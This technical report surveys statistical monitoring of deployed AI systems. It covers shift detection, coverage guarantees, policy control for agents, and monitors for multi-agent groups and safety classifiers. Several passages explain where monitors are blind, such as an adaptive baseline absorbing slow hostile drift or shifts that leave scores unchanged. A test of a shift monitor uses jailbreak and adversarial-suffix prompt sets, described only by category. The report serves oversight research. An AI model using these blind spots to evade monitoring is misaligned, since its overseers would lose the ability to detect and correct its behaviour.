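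Text formally meets the first condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of up to 100 tokens, a finite number. But a detector that assumes nothing about which prompts resemble each other can recognise a prompt as familiar only if that exact prompt was in its sample, and no sample could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

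*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the required sample size depend on the distribution. The algorithm determines when it has enough data, but nobody can guarantee a sample size in advance. Even under this definition, ruling out overlap is not sufficient for learnability. If unfamiliar cases make up a share α of the traffic, every algorithm has an error of at least α(1 − α) in some situation. With 10% unfamiliar traffic, that is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 10%.

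Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably possible under added assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one, the detector can accept a new input that lies within that distance of some past example and flag it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, a sample size fixed in advance is enough to keep wrong flags rare. Detection is also possible without this minimum distance if the probability density of the familiar or the unfamiliar data is smooth to a known degree.

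Measuring the distance between inputs is the hard part for prompts. "Is paracetamol safe for my kid?" and "Is paracetamol safe for my cat?" differ by one word, but a pharmacy library may have a good answer to the first and nothing on the second, even though paracetamol can kill a cat. A useful distance measure would have to place the two questions far apart while keeping thousands of harmless rewordings of the first close together.

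Commonly used detectors don't measure unfamiliarity directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two popular kinds, both built on a classifier trained only on familiar data. One flags inputs on which the classifier is uncertain, and the other flags inputs whose internal representation lies far from those seen in training. A classifier that has learned only to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck, because it never needed to learn what a dog looks like. A familiar photo that shows both a truck and a car can make it uncertain, because both labels are right.

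Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with the detection threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. At the same setting, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another passed more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. Detection improved only slowly with model size. Even the largest model they tested represented some unfamiliar images so much like familiar ones that a classifier trained on both kinds could not fully separate them. Models that estimate the probability of each input didn't solve the problem either, and in one test detection improved as the researchers made the probability model worse.

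Most of these tests use image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Failing to flag an unfamiliar input is also harmless if the model handles it well. In the first language dataset, for instance, the task was the same as in training and only the sentences differed.

Monitoring a whole stream is easier than judging single inputs, because a monitor can pool thousands of cases. It may detect that the proportion of questions about cats has grown without reliably classifying any one of them. Garg and colleagues describe detecting a shift in the inputs as possible but difficult, and estimating accuracy as impossible without further assumptions.

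### Groups hidden in the average

The pharmacy's 90% overall coverage can hide complete failure on drug interactions, but no method can guarantee coverage for every individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) therefore considers a guarantee in between, such as 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of cases.

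The pharmacy can achieve this crudely by running the whole service at 99.5% coverage. The lists then miss at most 0.5% of all questions, so even if every miss falls in a single group that makes up 5% of traffic, they miss at most a tenth of that group's questions. With 999 calibration cases, the threshold moves from the 900th smallest score to the 995th, which can make the lists much longer.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it must work for every distribution and the inputs vary continuously. Their bound implies that intervals for numerical predictions must be on average at least 90% as long as the shortest intervals that cover 99.5% of cases.

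The guarantee is difficult to establish because it must hold for every group. Suppose the lists miss the correct answer to 1% of all questions. Those questions and another 4% of traffic form a group of 5% with coverage of only 80%. A group has to be defined by its inputs, not by whether the system failed. But if no input ever repeats, the data can't rule out that some fine detail of the inputs identifies exactly the cases that fail.

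Naming the groups in advance avoids this problem. Barber and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each named group that is large enough, and give each input the most cautious threshold of the groups it belongs to. The guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the intervals stay reasonably short only if the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can divide in every possible way, is small compared with the sample size.

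One natural collection is "all prompts similar to this one", where each prompt is represented by a list of numbers and prompts are similar if their lists are close together. In a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, this collection is already too rich for a sample of 999 if the lists have 1,999 numbers or more, and some common representations of text are longer than that. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) recounts later work on other relaxed versions of the guarantee.

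Guarantees for named groups also require labelled examples from each group. Han and colleagues calculate how many their procedure needs when the groups are the classes that a classifier predicts. For 100 classes, with 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence in all of them together, it needs at least 79 labelled examples per class. If a class has fewer, the procedure includes it in every prediction set, which is valid but uninformative. Collecting 79 examples of a class that makes up 0.1% of traffic takes about 79,000 random cases.

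The pharmacy can probably list the kinds of question that matter to it. The operator of a general-purpose assistant can list medicine, law and programming, but she can't list the groups next month's users will form. If she didn't name a group, the guarantee covers it only as part of the overall average.

### Harms that happen once in a million cases

Suppose an operator wants to show that her assistant gives dangerous instructions less than once in a million interactions. She labels n interactions drawn at random and finds no dangerous ones. If the true rate were one in a million, this would happen with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, she needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

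n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million.

If she finds one dangerous case, she needs about 4.7 million cases in total. At two minutes per case, reviewing even 3 million takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The result covers only the period she sampled.

Noticing that a rare harm has become more common takes fewer labels. Suppose the tolerated rate is one in a million, the true rate is one in 100,000, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The delay approximation gives

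ln 100 / (1.40 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 328,000 labelled cases.

Here 1.40 × 10⁻⁵ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates. A bettor who knows the new rate multiplies her wealth by ten at each harmful case and loses nine millionths of it at each harmless one. She will usually need at least three harmful cases to reach 100. The last one can take her wealth well past 100, so her average delay may be up to 50% longer.

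The table shows both requirements for other rates, with the time they take at 100 labels a day.

| Tolerated harm rate | Clean cases needed to show the rate is lower | Cases needed to notice a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 (a month) | 327 (3 days) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (8 years) | 32,800 (11 months) |
| 1 in a million | 3 million (82 years) | 328,000 (9 years) |

Operators can also find harm through user reports, without random sampling. A customer who ends up in hospital may report it, and then the operator gets a label without reading any transcripts. This works for harms with visible consequences, but not for a slightly wrong dose that nobody connects with the assistant.

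She can also have her staff label only the cases that an automatic filter flags. Suppose the filter flags 1% of traffic and catches 90% of the harmful cases. Harm is then 90 times as common in the labelled cases as in all traffic, and she would notice the same tenfold rise after about 3,650 labels instead of 328,000. This gain depends on the filter continuing to catch 90% of harmful cases. If the rise comes from a new kind of harm that the filter doesn't recognise, it won't show up in the flagged cases. The filter also doesn't much reduce the labelling needed for certification, because she still has to show that the unflagged 99% of traffic is almost free of harm. Showing that the harm rate there is below one in a million takes another 3 million labelled cases with no harm among them.

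### What "unchanged" refers to

The pharmacy's argument started from the assumption that September's questions came from one stable reference distribution. If each prompt instead comes from its own distribution, because users and their tasks keep changing, then there is only one prompt from each distribution, and no data can show whether two of these distributions are equal. "Unchanged" then has no meaning until someone names a quantity that is supposed to stay the same.

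*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose models learn in several stages from different data, much of it undisclosed. An oddly formatted coding request can be ordinary compared with the first stage's text and unusual compared with a later stage's instructions. The paper calls a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or bound the possible shifts when designing the system, and argues that a method whose coverage is fixed at design time can't cover such a deployment. *OODBench* (2026) observes that models handling both images and text have open-ended, continuous categories, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data becomes ill-defined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares shift detection to monitoring a dynamical system rather than certifying a static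 classifier.

The argument by Wang and colleagues counts against any scheme that prepares for a fixed list of shifts. It is weaker against the monitors in this report, because their false-alarm bounds hold without such a list. Undisclosed training data also matter less to operators than Wang and colleagues suggest, because operators can sample their own traffic. Whether that traffic has a stable pattern is an open question.

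The pooled traffic of a large service may be steady even if single prompts are unpredictable, just as an insurer can predict the yearly total of accidents but not each one. Suppose flu questions make up 2% of the pharmacy's traffic for nine months and 14% in the three winter months, for a yearly average of 5%. A monitor calibrated on September raises an alarm every winter, while one that treats a whole year as a single case does not. Both results are correct because the monitors define "unchanged" differently.

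Pooling over time brings back the problem of hidden groups, with seasons in place of kinds of customer. If the lists miss every flu question and 5.3% of the others, coverage is 90% over the year but about 81% in winter.

Pooling also leaves fewer calibration cases. If the operator assumes only that whole weeks are exchangeable, a year of records gives her 52, no matter how many prompts each week contains. Even the most extreme week would then get a p-value of 1/53, or about 2%, so no single week could justify an alarm at the 1% level. Her records show how much the weekly figures have varied, but 52 calm weeks are weak evidence of how traffic will look after a product recall.

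Another reply is to track a single score, such as the model's confidence, which may be stable even when the prompts are not. The two-worlds argument applies again, because the monitor cannot distinguish between two kinds of traffic that produce the same scores. Suppose the assistant's average confidence is 0.95 on questions about opening hours, 0.60 on drug interactions and 0.80 on everything else. Opening hours rise from 10% to 30% of traffic and drug interactions from 5% to 20%, while the rest falls from 85% to 50%. Average confidence stays at 0.805, but coverage falls from 90% to about 76%, as in the earlier example.

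A monitor that followed the full spread of confidence scores would catch this shift but miss others. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with distance-based detectors. When they kept only the directions in the model's internal representation that best revealed one unfamiliar dataset, detection of that dataset improved and detection of the others got worse. Choosing a score in advance therefore means guessing which shifts will occur, and a broader monitor that avoids the guess is slower.

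The operator can also set a limit instead of using a reference distribution, as Timans and colleagues do with their tolerance on the expected loss. This limit is meaningful even if every prompt comes from a different distribution.

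## Proofs about agents that change their own data

The pharmacy's staff could compute a threshold from a sample of September's questions and apply it in October without changing what customers asked. This method no longer works when the threshold affects which cases arrive.

Suppose the assistant uses the refusal threshold described earlier, set so that it would have withheld 10% of September's replies. In October, the model and what customers want to know are unchanged, but half of the customers who get an apology reword their question and try again. Because these questions are hard, the assistant withholds 60% of its second replies. Out of 1,000 original questions, 100 end in an apology, 50 come back, and 30 of those end in another apology. The refusal rate is 130 in 1,050, or 12.4%, before anyone tries a third time.

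The problem is circular because the staff computed the threshold from data gathered under one policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions), and applying the threshold creates a new policy that produces different data. If they recalibrate on October's data, the new threshold will change the repeat questions again. In this example the effect is small and a few rounds of recalibration would probably settle the threshold, but in other cases each round makes the problem worse.

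### A controller that is safe only during calibration

The clearest proof comes from control engineering. A control barrier function assigns each state of a machine a number that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may only choose inputs that keep this number from falling below zero. To identify those inputs, the controller needs a model of how the machine responds. Since the model is never exactly right, engineers add a safety margin.

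*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that using conformal prediction to set the margin can fail completely. In this method, an engineer runs the machine many times, records the largest gap between predicted and actual motion in each run, and takes the 90% threshold of these gaps as the margin.

In the example, the state is a single number x, which is safe when it is at least 0. Each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and lasts 2 units of time. The controller sets an input u, and the model predicts that x changes at the rate u. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong, and its error has size (2 + x)|u|.

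During calibration the input is always −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but x rises, so every run is safe. The largest error in a run lies between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the starting point, and the 90% threshold is 1.34.

The engineer now builds this margin into the controller, which must satisfy

u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34

The rule requires that, under the model, x drift towards 0 only slowly, with a margin of 1.34. The old input of −0.3 breaks this rule everywhere between 0 and 1, so the controller applies the smallest input that satisfies it, which is 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that this input pushes x up, away from danger, but it actually pushes x down. Even a run that starts at 1 falls below 0 after about 0.63 units of time. The share of safe runs drops from 100% in calibration to 0% in deployment.

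The largest errors in deployment lie between 2.68 and 2.73, so they don't overlap with the calibration errors. A wider margin doesn't help, because at x = 0 the controller applies an input equal to the margin, and the model's error there is twice the input. The largest error in a run is therefore always at least double the margin. If the engineer recalibrated on the new runs, the margin would rise to 2.73 and the largest error in each run would rise to between 5.5 and 6.7, depending on the starting point.

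This doesn't contradict the conformal theorem, which covers new runs under the policy that produced the calibration runs. A change alarm could detect the problem quickly, because the error is at least 2.5 from the start of the first run. But a run that starts close to 0 would leave the safe region almost immediately, before anyone could act on the alarm.

The example is artificial, since few engineers would deploy a model that gets the direction of its own controls wrong. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also propose a repair, and it shows what an engineer has to know to avoid the failure. She updates the controller in rounds. In each round she computes the conformal threshold q from runs of the current controller, then adds an allowance for how much the errors could grow when the controller changes. If the largest error in a run grows by at most κ for each unit of change in the margin, the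 new margin must satisfy

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

With κ = 0.3, an old margin of 1 and a threshold of 1.2, the smallest margin that satisfies the rule is about 1.29. With that margin, the next controller keeps its runs safe with at least the chosen probability unless the calibration sample was unlucky, a risk that can also be set in advance. In the example above, κ is at least 2, and no margin satisfies the rule once the threshold exceeds the old margin, so the method correctly gives no certificate.

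The repair needs a bound on κ, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive from limits on how steeply the machine's true response, the model and the controller can vary. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. They also assume that the starting states come from the same distribution in every round.

In a simulation of a vehicle steering through a maze of 17 round obstacles, the target was for the error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered 66.8% of runs, recalibrating every round without an allowance covered 87.2%, and the full method covered 99.8%. The statistical guarantee failed for the two simpler methods, but all three kept every run safe because the controller had enough room to spare. In a second simulation, of an inverted pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

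### When only the agent's own choices change

Engineers can bound κ for a vehicle because they know roughly how vehicles respond. Nobody has such a bound for a language model's users, but there is a way to do without one if only the agent's policy changes.

Laboratories that use models to design proteins have this kind of problem. They train a model on proteins they have measured, and the model then proposes new ones that it predicts will work better. The new proteins differ from the old ones because the model picked them using the old data, but the link between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, credit a 2022 paper by Fannjiang and others with first formalising this situation, called feedback covariate shift. It is a form of the covariate shift described in the previous section, in which the new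 inputs depend on the data already seen.

The 2022 work handled one round of design by reweighting old cases, and later work extended it to many rounds. These methods produce valid prediction sets for a policy chosen in advance. The sets aren't guaranteed to be valid if an operator uses them to choose the policy, because the choice then depends on the same data.

Choosing among several policies can lead an operator to deploy an unsafe one. Suppose she tolerates harm in 5% of cases and has 20 candidate policies, each of which causes harm in 6%. She estimates each rate from a separate sample of 500 cases. Each candidate has about a 20% chance of looking safe by luck. The chance that at least one looks safe is almost 99%, and she will deploy one that does.

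*Conformal Policy Control*, some of whose authors also wrote *WATCH*, solves this for an operator who has an old policy that she knows to be safe enough and a new one that she hasn't tested. She usually can't say how the world will respond to an action. But she does know how likely each policy is to take it, because she has both policies in hand. This gives the identity

average loss under the new policy = average, over cases from the old policy, of (ratio × loss)

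where the ratio is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old one does. The response of the world appears on both sides and cancels out. *WATCH* has to estimate such ratios with a classifier, but here the operator can compute them.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant becomes an agent that handles refill requests. The old policy refers 90% of them to a pharmacist and places the order itself in the other 10%. One in a hundred referrals goes wrong, and so does one in five orders, so the average loss is 2.9%. The new policy places the order itself 60% of the time. A record of 1,000 cases under the old policy might contain 900 referrals with 9 errors, and 100 orders with 20 errors. The ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for orders and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for referrals. The estimated loss under the new policy is

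(20 × 6 + 9 × 0.44) / 1,000 = 12.4%

which is what the new policy would actually cause, and the pharmacy has learned it without letting the new agent handle a single request.

If the pharmacy tolerates a loss of 5%, it can't deploy the new policy as it stands, but it can deploy a mixture of the old and new policies. Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio of new to old probabilities at a number β. For each action, they take the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the old one's, then rescale the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the smaller number is 0.1 for orders and 0.4 for referrals. After rescaling, the agent places the order itself 20% of the time.

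The agent can use rejection sampling instead of computing the mixture directly, which would be impossible for free text because there are too many possible replies. The new policy drafts an action, and a filter keeps the draft with a probability of β times the old policy's probability divided by the new one's, or always if that number exceeds 1. With β = 1, the filter keeps every referral and one in six orders. Out of 100 drafts, 60 are orders and 40 are referrals, so the filter keeps 10 orders and all 40 referrals. Orders then make up 20% of the 50 actions taken, but the filter discards half of the drafts.

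The operator still has to choose the cap from a limited sample. She starts with the lowest cap, which gives back the old policy, and raises it step by step. At each step she computes the reweighted loss and adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. She stops as soon as the result exceeds her tolerance, and uses the last cap that passed. For the pharmacy's record the calculation looks like this:

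| Cap β | Requests the agent orders itself | Reweighted loss with the imaginary case | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (old policy) | 10% | 3.0% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.99% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 7.6% | 60% |
| 6 (new policy) | 60% | 12.9% | 100% |

A cap of 1 barely passes, and a cap of 1.01 fails. Starting with the most cautious cap matters because an operator who looked at all the caps and picked the least cautious one that seemed safe would repeat the mistake made with the 20 candidates.

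Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case in the data replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. The bound holds for a finite sample, and the new policy can come from any training method.

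### What policy control assumes

The proof requires a starting policy whose true loss is within the tolerance. It also requires the exact probabilities of actions under both policies, which an operator renting another company's model may not be able to get. In practice the exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

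The method provides little information about actions that the old policy rarely took. If the old agent issued a refund once in 100,000 cases, 1,000 past cases will almost certainly contain no refund, and the cap keeps the new agent close to that rate. A cautious operator would want this limit, but it prevents the agent from moving quickly to a new kind of task.

Long tasks have the same problem. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each step of a 50-step task, the ratio for the whole sequence is 1.2^50, or about 9,100. Hardly any past case would resemble what the new agent does, even though no single step differs by much. The cap would have to keep the agent very close to its old behaviour.

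The most important condition here is that the environment is stationary, meaning that the mix of requests and the way the world responds to a given action do not change. Prinster and colleagues state this condition in a footnote to their claim that the policies are the only difference between past and future data, and they return to it in their discussion. The environment may still respond to what the agent does. For example, a customer may get angry when the agent refuses a refill, and the identity still holds if customers respond to refusals in the same way under both policies.

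The pharmacy could easily break this condition. Once word spreads that the agent places orders without a pharmacist, people with expired prescriptions may start to use it. If orders then go wrong 40% of the time instead of 20%, the policy capped at β = 1 causes a loss of 8.8%, above the 5% the pharmacy tolerates. The ratios stay the same because they depend only on the agent's own probabilities. Prinster and colleagues suggest that operators use betting monitors such as *WATCH* to detect shifts in the mix of requests, and either recalibrate when it shifts or accept some gap in the guarantee. The pharmacy is then back to calibrate-then-monitor, though the monitor has one fewer kind of change to detect.

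### Medical answers and simulated molecules

The paper's experiment on medical questions tests a related method that Prinster and colleagues developed as a step toward the cap, not the cap itself. They used answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had written to the questions. Another model had split the answers into single claims, and each claim had been checked against a reference answer. The method deletes every claim whose confidence score falls below a threshold, to limit the share of false claims among those that remain.

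Standard methods for this kind of problem require that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter, but the share of false claims can rise. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true ones with 0.8 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 keeps all three, and a third of them are false. A threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false one. The new method therefore searches from the strict end and stops at the first threshold that fails, as in the search for the cap. Across 25 random splits of the data, it kept the average share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as existing methods. The threshold had no effect on which questions people asked, so the experiment didn't test self-caused shift.

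The experiment on biomolecular design does test the cap, but on synthetic functions that imitate the structure of such problems. Over several rounds, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, received scores for them, and trained on the results. Sequences that broke the rules of the simulated chemistry counted as infeasible. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose to more than 80% without a cap, but stayed near the researchers' chosen limit when a cap was used.

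With limits above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A limit of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation, but it is far above what an operator would set for harm to people. In a third experiment, a model chose which data points to learn from next, and the cap held violations of an artificial constraint at the target of 20% on three datasets.

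In all of these tests, the environment was stationary by design. The synthetic functions always gave the same sequence the same score, however often the model had proposed it. The results support the mathematics of the cap, including the claim that it can handle shifts the model causes itself. They don't show how often real deployments are stationary enough for the cap to apply.

### When other agents learn as well

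An agent that interacts with other agents can't assume its environment is stationary, because the others remember what it told them and change their behaviour. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates a small group of such agents to test how a monitor would respond.

The group had five agents, each made up of GPT-4o mini (a small OpenAI model) and a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, as the answer to "What is the weather today?" does. Each of these 10 answers had a 4% chance of changing at each step. Every agent started with different questions in its memory and received updates only on those, so it had to ask the others about the rest. At each step, every agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and stored the answers.

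In one version, the agents kept the first answer they received to each question. They soon settled into fixed behaviour, and their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. In the other version, they stored new answers and gave more weight to recent ones. Their accuracy on the changing questions was much higher, and the constant change in their behaviour was a sign that the system was working.

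Helm and colleagues then built a monitor in the style of Shewhart's control charts. They compared the answers of all the agents at all times, and used the differences to summarise the state of the whole group at each step as one number. The monitor raises an alarm if the latest number is too many standard deviations away from the average of a reference period. They tried two kinds of reference:

- The fixed baseline used steps 100 to 300 and never changed.
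- The adaptive baseline always used the latest 200 steps.

The group's number drifted below the fixed baseline's lower limit, so the monitor repeatedly raised false alarms. The adaptive baseline's limits moved with the group, and the number mostly stayed within them.

Helm and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind need an adaptive baseline, based on a simulation with one small group and one underlying model. Their method also computed the group's number for each step from the whole record, including later steps, which a live monitor couldn't do. They note that a live version would have to place new observations relative to some reference period. Even with an adaptive baseline, someone would therefore still have to decide what counts as normal use.

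### What an adaptive baseline forgets

Helm and colleagues prove a lemma that shows a weakness of the adaptive baseline. Suppose the baseline covers the latest w steps, and the monitored numbers are independent draws from one distribution until some moment, after which each is higher by a fixed amount. Once w steps have passed since the change, the monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as if nothing had happened.

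The monitor subtracts the window's average from the latest number and divides the result by the window's standard deviation. Once w steps have passed since the change, the latest number and every number in the window are higher by the same amount, which cancels out. The monitor therefore has at most one window length to detect the change.

The useful period can be much shorter. While the window contains both old and new numbers, its standard deviation is larger, which widens the alarm limits. With a 200-step window, limits three standard deviations wide and a very large change, the monitor raises an alarm at each of the first 20 steps or so, then stops once the new numbers make up about a tenth of the window. A corollary in the paper's appendix gives a longer period for large changes, but it assumes the change doesn't affect the window's standard deviation.

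Twenty alarms in a row are hard to miss, so a sudden change is a problem only if nobody responds. Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose the average of the monitored number drifts upwards by 0.001 standard deviations per step because the agents are learning something harmless. The average of the latest 200 steps lags about 100 steps behind, so it is only about 0.1 standard deviations below the current average. If the monitor's limits are three standard deviations either side of that lagging average, and the numbers follow a bell curve, the drift raises the chance of an alarm at each step from 0.27% to 0.28%. After 5,000 steps the group has moved by 5 standard deviations, but the monitor has raised almost no more alarms than it would have without the drift.

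With a fixed baseline, the measured shift includes all the drift since the start. After 3,000 steps, half of the numbers fall outside the baseline's limits, and after 5,000 steps, 98% do. All of these alarms are false because the drift is harmless.

An adaptive baseline absorbs slow hostile change in the same way as slow learning.

Lengthening the window from 200 to 2,000 steps widens the visible gap to one standard deviation and raises the chance of an alarm at each step to about 0.7%. The window length determines how fast a change can be and still count as normal, and the operator has to choose it without knowing how fast her agents will legitimately learn.

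Page's procedure accumulates evidence over many steps but has the same problem because, as Helm and colleagues point out, the forgetting comes from the baseline and not from the statistic. If the procedure compares each new number with a recent window, it accumulates evidence only while the change is entering the window. If it compares each number with a fixed reference, it also counts harmless drift as evidence.

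### Proof and conjecture

Helm and colleagues combine these results into a theorem about a tradeoff between learning and security. It states that an adaptive baseline tolerates legitimate learning but misses some hostile drift, while a fixed baseline detects hostile drift but does not tolerate legitimate learning. The proof covers only the failure of each baseline. A fixed baseline detects hostile drift only if the drift moves the monitored number, and no theorem can guarantee that in general.

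The conclusion of the proof about fixed baselines is also slightly too strong. According to the proof, the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 when a legitimate change exceeds the alarm limit. But if the numbers follow a bell curve and the change only just exceeds the limit, the probability at any one step is only a little more than one half. Over repeated observations, a false alarm soon becomes almost certain.

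A more serious limitation is the assumption that the monitored numbers are independent and come from one distribution as long as nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold in practice or in their own simulation, and say that the results extend to some dependent data with more work. The assumption also weakens the case for an adaptive baseline, because a fixed one would work well if the numbers came from one distribution in normal times. The lemma describes a single jump between two steady states, while the simulated group never reached a steady state. The lemma's main point still holds because the cancellation doesn't depend on the details of the distribution, but the exact alarm rates may be quite different for a real group of agents.

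Helm and colleagues go further and conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor of any kind can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect all hostile drift. They leave open whether this tradeoff persists for monitors that can read an agent's internal activations, reasoning or tool use.

A limited impossibility result follows from the two-worlds argument in the previous section. Suppose a group of agents gradually changes its answer about the price of a drug from $10 to $12. In one world, the price has risen and the agents are learning this from each other. In the other, the price is still $10 and the agents are spreading a mistake. If their messages are the same in both worlds, a monitor that reads only the messages can't have both a low false alarm rate in the first world and a high detection rate in the second.

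This argument fails if the monitor can look up the price. A monitor that tracks the loss against a fixed limit, as Timans and colleagues do, raises few alarms in the first world because the agents' answers are correct, and it raises an alarm in the second once enough of them are wrong. Its bound on false alarms also holds when the agent causes the shift, because the bound allows each case to depend on earlier ones, including the agent's own actions. So labels appear to offer a way around the conjecture, at least if "hostile drift" means drift that causes measurable harm.

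However, the labels must come from outside the group. If the operator uses another model as the judge, and the judge learns from the same conversations, it will also accept $12 as the correct price, and the recorded loss would stay low in both worlds. Zhang and colleagues' correction for a biased judge would still work, but only if a person regularly checks a random sample of the answers against the actual price list.

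## Experiments on streams of prompts and model outputs

The theorems limit false alarms but give little information about how long an alarm takes on real text. To measure this delay, researchers build a stream of prompts or outputs, change it at a known point and count the cases that pass before the monitor reacts. Four studies from 2026 tested monitors or recalibrated guarantees in roughly this way. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers changed and which data they used to represent normal traffic.

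### An abrupt change in a safety classifier's scores

Many chat services pass each prompt through a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. Labels showing whether prompts were actually harmful rarely arrive in time to check the classifier, so an operator may monitor its scores instead. In the single-author preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a monitor on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters.

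The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every score, it computes the share of each group at or below that score, and it tracks the largest difference between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For example, if half the latest scores exceed 0.5 and none of the scores from the start do, the statistic is at least 0.5. Leong set the alarm threshold so that about 97% of 50 streams of harmless prompts stayed below it.

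Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts with a computer-optimised string of text at the end

Four classifiers, five sets, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in all of them. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a parallel stream without a change. This happened in 694 runs, or 86.8%. Of the other 106 runs, 68 had an alarm that came too early and 45 had an alarm on the unchanged stream. These counts include 7 runs with both faults.

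The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100, which is less than four seconds of traffic at a million prompts a day. False alarms are the bigger problem at that scale. The unchanged streams were 500 prompts long, and 5.6% of them set off an alarm. At that rate, the same traffic would produce about 110 false alarms a day.

The delay also depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For paraphrased prompts, it was 28 and 35 prompts with the small classifiers, but 70 and 86 with the large ones. For the optimised strings, it was about 28 prompts with both large classifiers and 37 with DeBERTa. Leong concludes that operators should tune the monitor for each classifier and shift, but they can't do this for a shift they haven't seen.

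The main limitation is that Leong constructed the shift by replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm, because its scores would be low before the change and high after it. Leong states that the test measures how quickly the monitor detects a change in the scores, not whether accuracy fell. If the classifier had scored the new prompts as safe, its scores would have resembled the reference scores and the monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, as the two-worlds argument predicts.

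One of the altered sets also shows that the monitor reacts to harmless changes. The test software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts before they reached the classifiers. The monitor still raised an alarm after 25 to 47 prompts on average, depending on the classifier.

In the main test, all prompts after the change were of the new kind. Leong also simulated smaller changes for DeBERTa, in which only a fraction of the prompts were of the new kind. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to catch the change in at least 80% of streams, and then took about 365 prompts. Page's CUSUM procedure, which accumulates evidence instead of looking at one window at a time, caught a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. At 12%, CUSUM needed 88 prompts, while the KS monitor needed about 1,400 and missed the change in almost half of the streams.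 The simulated scores came from a bell curve fitted to the paraphrase results, and each detector started exactly when the change did, which an operator could not arrange in practice.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

The harmless prompts in these tests all came from one dataset. Real traffic mixes types of text such as conversation, code and fiction, and classifiers score these differently even when all of them are safe. Leong therefore assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and ran the monitor on them with its old threshold, using only DeBERTa. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed prompts, the rate fell to 2.6%.

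Creative writing caused most of the problems. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before the test, along with every other prompt that scored above 0.5. An operator can't remove such prompts from her traffic, so the rate in practice could be higher than 23.4%. It is also unclear from the test whether CUSUM handles mixed traffic better. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

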